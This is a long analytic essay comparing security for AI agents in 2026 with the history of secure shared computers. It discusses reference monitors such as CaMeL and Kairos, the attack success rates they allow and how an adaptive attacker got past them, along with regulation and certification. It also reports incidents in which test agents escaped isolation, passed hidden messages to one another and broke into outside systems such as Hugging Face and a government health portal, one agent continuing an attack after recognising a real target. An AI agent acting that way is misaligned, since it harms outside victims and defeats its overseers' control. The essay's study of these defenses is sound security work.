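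The count also gives every mechanism equal weight, so a missing debugger counts as much as a missing barrier between trusted and untrusted text. It leaves out the model's own resistance to injection, and the experiments did not measure how often attacks succeed. A sandbox around the whole agent may greatly limit the damage, but it does not change the labels for protections inside the agent. The map is useful as a list of things to build, but the proportion of mechanisms missing does not measure how dangerous agents are or how close they are to being secure.

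### The three classical requirements

Li and colleagues also judged existing defenses by the same three requirements. They concluded that designs like CaMeL's check every access and resist tampering, but that people can only partly verify them. The first two judgments seem generous.

Whether a monitor checks every access depends on where it sits. CaMeL checks calls to the tools its builders have declared, but a script that an agent writes and runs can act without making any such call, as Hempel and colleagues point out. The monitor also fails if the agent has its own passwords. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), written on behalf of a company that proposes such a monitor, stresses this problem. An email assistant with a permanent access token, for example, can contact the mail server directly. The monitor should hold the token instead, and the server should refuse requests from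 anyone else.

An attacker can't persuade ordinary code to ignore a rule, but an agent with access to the right files can change the code's settings. Amp did this, and the experiments suggest that other agents could too. The approval models in two of the coding agents have another weakness, because their input includes text the agent wrote.

Verification is hard even for modest programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python, such as variables whose type can change while a program runs, make CaMeL's plans difficult to analyse, and recommends a purpose-built language. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a flaw in how the interpreter labels data. If a program sets a variable to "yes" when an email mentions a merger and leaves it at "no" otherwise, the variable reveals whether the email mentions a merger without containing any of its text. The interpreter sometimes still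 labels that variable as trusted. This is an implementation mistake that better code or a formal proof could remove.

### A policy nobody has written

Improving the monitor's code cannot supply a missing policy. When the Anderson panel proposed a table of permissions, the military already had clearances and labelled documents to base it on. An agent's user provides only a typed sentence, so the monitor has no comparable set of rules to enforce.

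Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a programmer who tells an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". Under least privilege, the only things the agent may do on the site are open that issue's page and write in its comment box. The programmer then asks for a summary of the same issue. If the page refers to a second issue, a good summary may require reading that one too. The right policy has changed twice in a minute, and by now the agent has read text that a stranger may have written. Clearing the agent's working text before setting a new policy would be safe, but it would erase all the information the agent had gathered.

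On a phone, an app's developer requests a fixed set of permissions because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent has no equivalent developer, so someone or something else has to set the policy. An administrator can write general rules, but these will be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. A model can derive rules from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted, but it may misunderstand the request. The agent can ask the user for permission, but the user may approve without reading.

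*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy matches what the user meant, and calls this an open research problem. This limits the whole approach, because a monitor can guarantee that budget notes go only to people on a list but cannot determine whether Bob's new address belongs on it.

### Kairos waits before deciding

A monitor that must allow or refuse each action immediately often has too little evidence. Hempel and colleagues designed Kairos partly to avoid this problem. It can postpone the decision until the action is about to become irreversible.

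Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks what crosses the machine's boundary. Tool calls and scripts written by the agent both reach the boundary as file and network operations, so the agent cannot avoid the monitor by switching tools. A short policy lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. Kairos refuses any action that a rule forbids. It allows an action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source and the policy lets the data go to its destination. It holds all other actions.

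While Kairos holds a file change, the agent works on a private copy of the files. If Kairos holds an outgoing message, the agent receives a stand-in reply and continues working. Later, a second language model, which has no tools, reads the user's request, the record of what the agent has done and the untrusted text that led to the action, then releases or refuses the held action. Kairos can't hold requests whose answers the agent needs, such as requests to fetch a web page, so the second model has to decide on those immediately.

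For example, a coding agent might follow an online guide and install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project. Many legitimate guides include this step, and the policy cannot distinguish them from malicious ones, so Kairos holds the change. The agent continues working. When it saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy blocks that message, which gives the second model clear evidence to discard the script.

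Hempel and colleagues compared several defenses on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. One defense, Progent, uses a model to derive rules for tool calls from the user's request.

| Defense | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| Progent | 78.2% | 11.5% |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would otherwise hold | 42.7% | about the same as full Kairos |
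| Kairos | 85.1% | 2.7% |

In runs without an attack, the policy alone released 83 per cent of the actions, and the second model wrongly refused only one of the rest. Waiting hurt performance on more open-ended tasks, because later steps often depended on an action that Kairos was holding. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1 per cent of those tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5 per cent without a defense.

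The test did not use the virtual machine. AgentDojo simulates its tools inside a single program, so an adapter passed the simulated calls to Kairos. The figures therefore measure how well the policy and the second model decide, but not whether an agent could get past the boundary. Kairos also traces a value's origin by looking for matching text, so an agent could defeat the tracing by disguising the value.

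An attacker who adapted to Kairos succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases on a related benchmark with a weaker model. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. The second model treated the attacker's instructions in that document as approved by the user. The request to find Bob's new address in the mail has the same weakness, because it asks the agent to trust an email.

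### The print spooler again

The designers of multilevel systems faced a similar trade-off when they exempted the print spooler from the Bell–LaPadula rules. The strict version of Kairos is also impractical, completing half as many tasks as the full version. Kairos makes its exemption for the second model. This model, which Hempel and colleagues call the point of "declassification", is the only way an untrusted value can influence a released action or sensitive data can reach a destination the policy has not cleared.

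The exemption is narrower than the spooler's in one respect, because the second model decides only on actions that the policy passes to it and cannot overturn a refusal. But it is harder to justify. Engineers could read a spooler's code and try to show that it never mixed documents of different levels. They can't do that for a language model, and this one has to read the attacker's text to decide. Kairos guarantees that nothing takes effect until the monitor releases it, if its assumptions about the boundary hold. Researchers can still only measure how often the monitor releases the right things, as they do for a model trained to resist injection.

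An owner can reduce this dependence by forbidding some actions, such as deleting a project's history. The second model cannot release those actions, however persuasive the attacker's text is. Hempel and colleagues left such rules out of their tests because writing them would have used advance knowledge of the attacks. Bans are probably the easiest part of an agent's policy to write in advance, because they don't depend on what the user wants from a given task.

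## Who funds, buys, tests and regulates: the Pentagon then, the agent market now

CaMeL and Kairos are research systems. Whether companies build similar controls into the agents they sell depends on who pays for the work, what customers ask for and what the law requires. In the 1970s and 1980s, almost all the pressure to build secure operating systems came from the US Department of Defense.

### One department as funder, customer and judge

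The Defense Department paid for most of the research on security kernels, through the Air Force, ARPA and the NSA. It was also the main customer for multilevel systems, because few other organizations had clearances to enforce. From 1981 an evaluation centre inside the NSA graded the products. The department could therefore have paid for a kernel, certified it and then required it in every contract.

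In practice, different offices held these roles and often worked against each other. One office stopped the Air Force's research in 1976 to save money. Procurement officers asked for strong security and then waived the requirement. By the late 1980s, the government had lowered its general target to "C2 by '92".

The department also bought too little to influence manufacturers. IBM alone had planned to spend five times as much on computer security as the Anderson panel wanted for its prototype. Honeywell's secure minicomputer sold so poorly that the company estimated an A1 rating for the next version would bring in only one or two more orders.

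The department also couldn't point to much visible harm. The best-known public incident came late, in November 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program disabled several thousand computers on the internet. Within weeks, DARPA (formerly ARPA) set up a centre to coordinate responses to such emergencies. DEC still cancelled its VAX kernel two years later.

| | Shared computers, 1967 to the 1990s | AI agents, late 2026 |
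|---|---|---|
| Research funder | mainly the Department of Defense | AI companies, universities, philanthropy and government institutes |
| Main buyer | government for the high grades, business for everything else | businesses and consumers |
| Evaluator | one government centre, free of charge | private auditors and testers, government institutes and the developers themselves |
| Law and liability | Pentagon directives; offices that approved a system were not liable if it failed | state laws for large developers, EU product rules, voluntary US commitments |
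| Visible harm | mostly tiger-team demonstrations until the late 1980s | published break-ins, some with named victims |
| Product change | several years between hardware generations | a new model every few months |

Agent security research has no patron comparable to the Pentagon. Google DeepMind produced CaMeL, staff of three competing companies helped test the 12 defenses that adaptive attackers broke, and British and American government institutes helped build a benchmark of injection attacks. The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, the security company Palo Alto Networks and RAND (Willis Ware's former employer) brought researchers together to list the open problems, which Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) set out in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*. With this many funders, a single budget cut like the one in 1976 would do less damage. But some of the leading research comes from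 companies whose own products are being studied.

### Break-ins by agents in 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents were looking for answers to test problems, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Of the problems they discussed, 93 per cent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately but found ways to leave one another messages and shared what they discovered.

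OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but the company had missed earlier signs. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Testing resumed, and the company did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

OpenAI disclosed its part the next day. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, and the company found a fourth in August. Each time, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package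 in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it before the repository removed it about an hour later. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was a real company and continued the attack. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because Claude had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It also gave METR, an independent evaluation organization, wide access to investigate. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but the episode is a good reason not to rely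 on a developer's first account of its own incident.

These cases are weak evidence about products people buy, because the models had instructions to hack and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI put on released models. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Better isolation of the tests would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, though perhaps not the one the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

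An Australian case is harder to dismiss. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into the government's Medicare Statistics Portal and opened both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) adds that the agent was working on a health research task, which is much closer to what customers use agents for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, apparently unaware of the Medicare break-in.

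OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach, and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the case in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have affected three other government systems. Emails and texts later showed delays inside the Australian government too, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

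The incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 concerned a different part of agent security from EchoLeak. The agents acted on their own in pursuit of a task, and no published account lists prompt injection as a cause.

### Voluntary guidance from US agencies

The main American guidance came in October 2026, about three months after OpenAI's disclosure. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices. NIST and the NSA wrote it together, but in 1980 the NSA's director objected when Stephen Walker wanted to put the computer evaluation centre at NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards. US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI.

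The practices cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. An organization should give an agent only the access its task requires, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway and, where possible, restrict it to an approved list of destinations. It should be able to stop the agent quickly. Afterwards it should check its containment before restarting the agent, tell the affected parties and the government, and share information publicly. Much of this would have been familiar to Saltzer and Schroeder. The agencies also tell organizations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Designers of shared computers expected this from hostile users, but organizations using agents must expect it from their own software.

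The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA applies mainly to organizations that train or test very capable agents, and "may also apply" to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Prompt injection falls outside this definition, because an agent that forwards invoices when a stranger's email tells it to is following an attacker's instructions. The controls in the guidance would also limit the damage from prompt injection, but the agencies wrote them with laboratories in mind. Parnes (2026) criticizes the guidance in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* for leaving the victims of such incidents dangerously exposed.

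NIST has two other projects that apply more directly to products. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) continues a series on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. If an email assistant had its own identity instead of using its user's credential, the mail server could let it read messages but not send them.

The other project is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin and colleagues, a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. NIST published it on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Evaluators in the 1980s spent years arguing about the phrase "named objects", so agreed definitions could save a lot of time. But a grading scheme would also need requirements that a product can pass or fail, which the draft does not provide.

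### What industry reports ask for

In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The paper recommends predictable controls outside the model and warns against relying only on detecting prompt injection. It also passes on a rule of thumb that the danger to private data rises sharply when an agent can access that data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. For riskier uses, a company can forbid any one agent from having all three capabilities.

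This rule is easier to apply than a policy about what the user intended, because it depends only on how the company has configured the agent. But an ordinary email assistant has all three capabilities. The company could let it read mail only from known senders, or send mail only to approved recipients, but some users would find the assistant much less useful.

The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a "shared responsibility" of model developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers, outside services and users. The description is accurate, since one company trains the model, another may write the runtime, a third supplies the tools and the user hands over the passwords. But dividing the responsibility makes it harder to say who should fix a weakness or what an evaluator should grade. The NSA's centre could give Honeywell a schedule of corrections for Multics because Honeywell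 was responsible for nearly all of the system.

The forum also reports that many agent security issues have no standard benchmarks or adversarial testing methods. Nichols and colleagues had asked for a standard test environment a year earlier, because without one researchers could not compare defenses directly. They also asked for a common reference architecture, so that everyone would use the same names for an agent's parts, and for a way to label an agent's versions. A version number identifies an ordinary program fairly well, but an agent's model, memory and tools can each change separately, and the agent may behave differently even when none of them has changed.

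### Rules for developers and rules for products

American policy in 2026 has mostly concerned the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models. On 29 September, six of these companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented it as an example of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

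*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the accord's deadlines, the first of which is 31 December. By then, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a review by an independent committee of its board. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Microsoft, whose Copilot had the EchoLeak flaw.

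State laws are binding. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), explains the Illinois audits. The table adds three EU laws as adopted in 2024.

| Law | When it applies | Whom it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | since January 2026 | frontier developers | published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
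| New York RAISE Act | from 1 January 2027 | frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | from the start of 2027 | large frontier developers | annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | in stages | developers of the most capable models; makers and users of "high-risk" systems | incident reports and protection of the model; resistance to attack in high-risk systems |
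| EU Cyber Resilience Act | reporting from September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | makers of software and connected devices | secure design, security updates, reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| EU Product Liability Directive | products sold after 9 December 2026 | makers of products, including software | compensation for people whom a defective product harms |

None of the three state laws sets a standard for how well an email assistant must resist a malicious message. California's law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A break-in like the one at the Medicare portal would probably not count as a reportable incident. The law applies to companies that train very large models, so a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model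 generally has no duties under it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating agents as products. It covers software that customers install, which would include many coding agents, but services that run entirely on the provider's computers mostly fall under other rules. The AI Act's requirement to resist attack applies to uses such as screening job applicants, but usually wouldn't cover an ordinary office assistant.

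Compensation is still uncertain. The Product Liability Directive lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but a company whose agent leaked its invoices could not claim under it. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply when an AI system gains unauthorised access. Hacking offences usually depend on somebody's intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent breaks in without instructions. The Pentagon's offices did not have to pay when a system they had approved failed, and many agent developers may likewise not have to pay outsiders when their agents fail.

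### One private certificate, and no grades

As of December 2026, no well-known scheme grades agents the way the Orange Book graded operating systems. A less prominent one may exist, perhaps in China or the EU or under the Common Criteria. But a purchasing officer who wants to require the equivalent of "B2 or better" for an agent has no widely accepted scale to cite.

The closest equivalent for AI agents is AIUC-1, a certification launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The security executive Lenny Zeltser explains how it works in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. It has more than 50 controls and covers prompt injection and unauthorised actions. The agent's maker picks an auditor, who collects evidence and writes a report. AIUC runs technical tests, which it repeats every quarter, and requires a full audit every year. The Cloud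 Security Alliance, an industry group, describes the outcome as a decision on whether the agent conforms, so there are no higher or lower classes.

The audit has some substance. Sensiba, a firm provisionally approved to conduct it, says in its marketing that auditors must review the agent's production code, settings and logs, and that the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Insurtech Insights reports in *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* that the first agents insured through the scheme went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

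If an agent resisted all 5,000 attacks, and the attacks were independent, its owner could be 95 per cent confident that attacks of the same kind succeed less than about 0.06 per cent of the time. That would be useful to know, but it would not apply to an attacker who studies the agent and designs a different kind of attack. This is partly why the Orange Book required evidence about a system's design. AIUC-1 has nothing like A1's formal specification and proof.

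AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. Zeltser advises buyers to check these details, because a certificate for "the agent" may not apply to the version they use. Windows NT's C2 rating had a similar weakness when it covered only computers with no network connection.

The company that wants the certificate pays for the assessment, whereas under the Orange Book the government evaluated products for free. The NSA's evaluators had no commercial reason to please a manufacturer and little reason to hurry. An auditor who depends on repeat business has reason to please the client and to work quickly.

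AIUC's interests are even more complicated, because it writes the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Schellman, the first approved auditor, has outside accreditation for another standard, ISO 42001, but its authority to audit against AIUC-1 comes from AIUC. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous.

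AIUC's founders reply that if they certify bad agents, they will have to pay the claims. This does set AIUC apart from a credit rating agency, and it gives AIUC a reason to test for losses its policies cover, but much less reason to look for harms they exclude. A young insurer also collects fees and premiums immediately, while the losses may take years to appear.

Several other schemes have similar names but assess something else:

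- ISO 42001 certifies how a company manages its AI systems, and ISO (2025) has published requirements for the bodies that issue those certificates.
- A framework from OWASP, a non-profit software security group, helps organizations judge whether their governance is keeping up with their use of agents, according to Poireault (2026), in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*.
- Singapore has published a guide to testing agents and will accredit the firms that do the testing, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports.
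- ISC2, which certifies security professionals, expects to offer an AI security exam in early 2027, according to Poireault (2026), in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*.
- TRACE is an open standard for collecting evidence about running agents that the hardware itself vouches for. Poireault (2026) describes it in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*.

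Some of these could become parts of a grading scheme. Singapore's accreditation deals with a shortage of skilled evaluators, which also troubled the NSA's centre, where evaluators were often recent graduates. Nichols and colleagues say few people know how to attack agents to test them, and warn that this knowledge quickly goes out of date.

### Will the market push harder than the Pentagon did?

The best reason to think so is that ordinary businesses are the main customers for agents. Highly secure operating systems were a sideline for manufacturers like DEC, which could cancel one without losing its other customers. A company that sells agents to handle email and payments can't treat security as something only a few customers worry about. Zeltser says that business buyers have started asking vendors about agent security, and vendors can point to AIUC-1 in response.

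Visible harm has also made AI companies react faster than the Pentagon did. Anthropic stopped a whole class of tests on the day it found suspicious records, and OpenAI delayed training runs. The Pentagon took more than two years to make the Orange Book binding on its own agencies. Some of those agencies saw no proven threat, which few people could say about AI agents now.

Insurance could give vendors a financial reason to improve their agents even when customers can't judge the improvement themselves, an incentive the Pentagon never found a way to create. Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, told Fortune (2025) that certified agents could get better terms, just as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

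But customers have so far accepted a lot of risk for convenience. Several popular coding agents run with all their user's authority by default, and restrictions that would make an email assistant safer also make it less useful. Buyers in the 1980s made a similar choice when they refused a secure kernel because it lacked Ethernet. However, they had government ratings to guide them, while today's buyers mostly have the vendors' own test results.

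The 2026 incidents may not change this much. Most of them happened in laboratories, and the obvious remedy is to isolate the tests better, which a developer can do without making its email assistant more resistant to a stranger's message. The losses also fell largely on outsiders. Hugging Face, the Australian government and the company whose scanner ran Anthropic's malicious package had not chosen to run the agents that broke in, so they could not have protected themselves by buying more secure agents.

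For the same reason, insurance depends on the law. A liability insurer cares about damage to outsiders only if its customer might have to pay for it. The insurer also needs data on past losses to set prices, and losses from last year's models may not predict losses from this year's. Until it has better data, it can protect itself by capping payments or excluding losses from prompt injection, which is easier than persuading vendors to redesign their agents.

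I expect the market to do more than the Pentagon did to spread basic protections, such as restricted environments and separate identities for agents, because they are cheap, customers can ask for them by name and auditors can check them. I am much less confident that the market will pay for high assurance. The Pentagon was a weak customer, but it funded the reference monitor, the Bell–LaPadula model and years of work on proof that had almost no commercial buyers. Agent developers can reuse those ideas, and AI has made proofs far cheaper, so they may need less outside funding. Somebody still has to decide that a tested agent is not good enough for a particular job, and be willing to pay more or wait longer for one whose design outsiders have analysed. Governments are the most likely to do that, since they already have secrets to protect and Australia's has had a recent break-in.

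## Which delays may repeat and what dates follow

For shared computers, 16 years passed between a public statement of the security problem and graded criteria. Shortening that interval in proportion to AI's faster development gives a date for agents that depends almost entirely on which events one chooses to match. The causes of the old delays are a better guide, because some have largely disappeared and others have got worse.

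### Two histories, six milestones

| Milestone | Shared computers | Years after 1967 | AI agents, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement of the problem | 1967 | 0 | 2022 or 2023 |
| General design principle | 1972 | 5 | between 2023 and 2026, depending on which proposal counts |
| Working system | 1974 | 7 | 2025, in the laboratory |
| Graded criteria from an authority | 1983 | 16 | not reached |
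| Product certified at a high grade | 1984 or 1985 | 17 or 18 | not reached |
| Routine basic protection | early 1990s for large buyers, 2000s for home computers | about 25 to 35 | not reached |

Honeywell's SCOMP probably received the first A1 rating late in 1984, though sources disagree about the date. MacKenzie and Pottinger give 1985, and the final evaluation report, by Padilla and Benzel (1985), *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1*, is dated 23 September 1985, apparently months after the decision. But the yearly totals in Lipner's table of evaluations add up only if the rating came in 1984. Benzel (1984), in *Analysis of a Kernel Verification*, still described SCOMP as under evaluation. In January 1985 Glass (1985), an engineer with a MITRE address, wrote in *Unix (In)Security* that the centre had already certified it.

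The date when protection became routine depends on the type of user. By the early 1990s, nearly every commercial operating system a government office could buy had gone through a C2 evaluation. Home users waited about ten years longer for routine protection.

The third milestone is as modest for agents as it was in 1974. CaMeL has run on benchmarks and staged tasks, and MITRE's kernel was also a laboratory prototype that nobody could buy.

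The fourth milestone is harder to judge because a private certificate is spreading. The Cloud Security Alliance announced in June 2026 that companies in its public registry could display the AIUC-1 mark. In October the American accountants' institute joined AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A month later BlackLine, which sells accounting software, said it was the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These are signs of demand, but AIUC-1 has no grades and no government backing, so it doesn't meet the definition of the fourth milestone.

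### Scaling one history to fit the other

The calculation that follows is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that agents pass through the same stages as shared computers, with every interval shorter by the same factor. Let *s* be the year in which someone stated the agent problem and *p* the year of the design principle. The old interval between those two events was five years, and graded criteria came 16 years after the start. So:

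year of graded criteria = *s* + 16 × (*p* − *s*) / 5

Prompt injection in 2022 and CaMeL in 2025 are three years apart, so the factor is 3/5, or 0.6. Multiplying sixteen years by 0.6 gives 9.6 years, which, counted from 2022, puts graded criteria near 2032. Other choices of dates are just as defensible.

| Interval for shared computers | Interval for agents | Factor | Graded criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
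| 1967–1972, problem to principle | 2022–2025, first prompt injections to CaMeL | 0.6 | 2032 |
| 1967–1972 | 2023–2025, first account of the remote attack to CaMeL | 0.4 | 2029 |
| 1967–1972 | 2022–2023, first prompt injections to Willison's outline of two models | 0.2 | 2025 |
| 1967–1972 | 2022–2026, first prompt injections to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | 0.8 | 2035 |
| 1961–1972, CTSS to principle | 2023–2025, tool-using agents to CaMeL | 0.18 | 2027 |

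The results range from 2025, which has already passed, to 2035. Moving the date of the principle one year later makes the result 3.2 years later. Moving the start date one year later makes the result 2.2 years earlier, so by this method a field that notices its problem later will solve it sooner. One could even defend the 2025 result by counting AIUC-1 as graded criteria.

The method also fails if the factor comes from the interval between a design and its working code. MITRE's kernel came two years after the Anderson panel's report, but CaMeL's design and working code came out together. The factor would therefore be zero, which would put every later milestone in 2025.

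Using different historical landmarks makes matters worse. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares present agent frameworks to Linux and Windows NT, and places the step from "functional" to "trustworthy" in the next generation. Its example of a functional but insecure system is a version of Unix from 1975, and its examples of trustworthy ones include seL4. The proof of seL4's code came in 2009, so that single step took 34 years.

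A bigger problem is that the later intervals can't be shortened the way the early ones were. Researchers found a design principle for agents in only a few years because they could borrow one from 1972, but nobody can borrow a grading scheme, a staff of evaluators or a group of willing customers.

### Where the time went

More than half of the 16 years passed after MITRE's kernel was running, while the Pentagon lost and rebuilt its programme and then drafted the criteria. The date a laboratory kernel first runs is therefore a poor guide to when criteria will follow.

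Seven causes account for most of the delay, before 1983 and afterwards.

| Cause | Its effect on shared computers | Likely effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Defining security | about four years of modelling, then decades of dispute | longer |
| Labour for proof | code proof dropped from the criteria | much shorter |
| Lost funding | the main programme ended in 1976 | less likely to repeat |
| Disputes between agencies | about a year | similar, between different parties |
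| Slow evaluation | two to five years per product at the top grade | repeats, unless certificates cover only the stable parts |
| Weak demand | few products above C2 | repeats for high assurance, shorter for basic protection |
| Changing hardware | finished systems were out of date | longer |

**Defining security** was hard even for an organization that already had clearances and labelled documents. Bell and LaPadula worked on their model from 1972 to 1976, and by the late 1980s it had lost its dominance. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the first important alternative, noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI International developed in the 1980s. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. This definition covers covert channels, which Bell and LaPadula had to treat separately. Critics replied that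 it worsened the conflict between security and usefulness, because on almost any shared machine one user's work affects another's in some way.

The difficulty begins earlier for agents, because the user of an email assistant has usually never decided which strangers' requests it may act on. Noninterference would also rule out much of the assistant's intended use, since a stranger's email is supposed to affect what the user sees and sometimes what the assistant does. Narrow rules, such as a list of approved recipients, avoid these problems and will probably mature first.

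**The labour needed for proof** has fallen more than any other requirement, now that AI can write proofs in weeks. But the shortage of labour did not delay the Orange Book, which dropped the A2 class, the one that required a proof of the code, and was published without it. Easier proof may therefore raise the highest grade in a future scheme without making the scheme arrive sooner.

**Lost funding** resulted from one sponsor's decision. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a later judgement that the loss caused a "hiatus" from which the Defense Department had trouble recovering. Agent security research has many sponsors. A general fall in AI spending could still hurt several of them at once, but it would probably also slow the spread of agents.

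**Disputes between agencies** cause less delay than one might think. Walker first proposed a civilian evaluation centre about a year before the NSA opened its own, although a formal directive came only in 1982. The two agencies behind that dispute, NIST and the NSA, now write guidance together, as they did with CISA in October 2026. A newer source of delay is that nobody is clearly responsible for grading agents. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, and ExecutiveGov lists promoting industry-led standards among the initiative's priorities. That suggests the US government would rather have companies write standards than grade agents itself.

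**Slow evaluation** is likely to recur and be a worse problem for AI agents. Honeywell asked for SCOMP's evaluation in the summer of 1982, a year before the final criteria existed, and waited more than two years. Blacker's evaluation took five years. If a computer of that period stayed on sale for eight years, a two-year evaluation used up a quarter of that time. If a developer replaces an AI model after six months, an evaluation of only six or seven weeks uses up the same share.

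Evaluators could work that fast if they relied on automated attacks, but they would have little time to study a design. Alternatively, they could evaluate the runtime and the monitor thoroughly, since these change less often, and test each new model briefly. This would work only if the monitor's guarantees hold whichever model is inside.

**Weak demand** seems likely to repeat only in part, with buyers asking for basic protections but few paying for analysed designs, as the last section described.

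**Changing hardware** reduced the need for DEC's VAX kernel because office workers had moved from shared machines to workstations. MacKenzie and Pottinger argue that something similar happened across the field. Around 1980, specialists broadly agreed that the problem was to build a secure operating system for a shared mainframe, and they broadly agreed on how to solve it. A decade later, networks had replaced that problem with many others. Agent security already shows signs of the same change. Most published defenses protect one agent working for one user, while companies have begun to connect several agents that pass work to each other. Even careful criteria for single agents could be obsolete by the time they are published.

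### Faster repairs and faster attacks

Old theory shortened the first stages, and it can still save time because designers of agents don't need to rediscover that a monitor has to check every access. But products only partly use this knowledge. Pirch and colleagues observe that agent products often express their security policies as natural-language instructions or runtime checks, which a less privileged component does not always enforce. Old theory also doesn't cover every problem. Li and colleagues list five for which no defense from operating systems transfers, because agent systems lack the property the defense relies on, such as an activity log that the program under investigation can't change.

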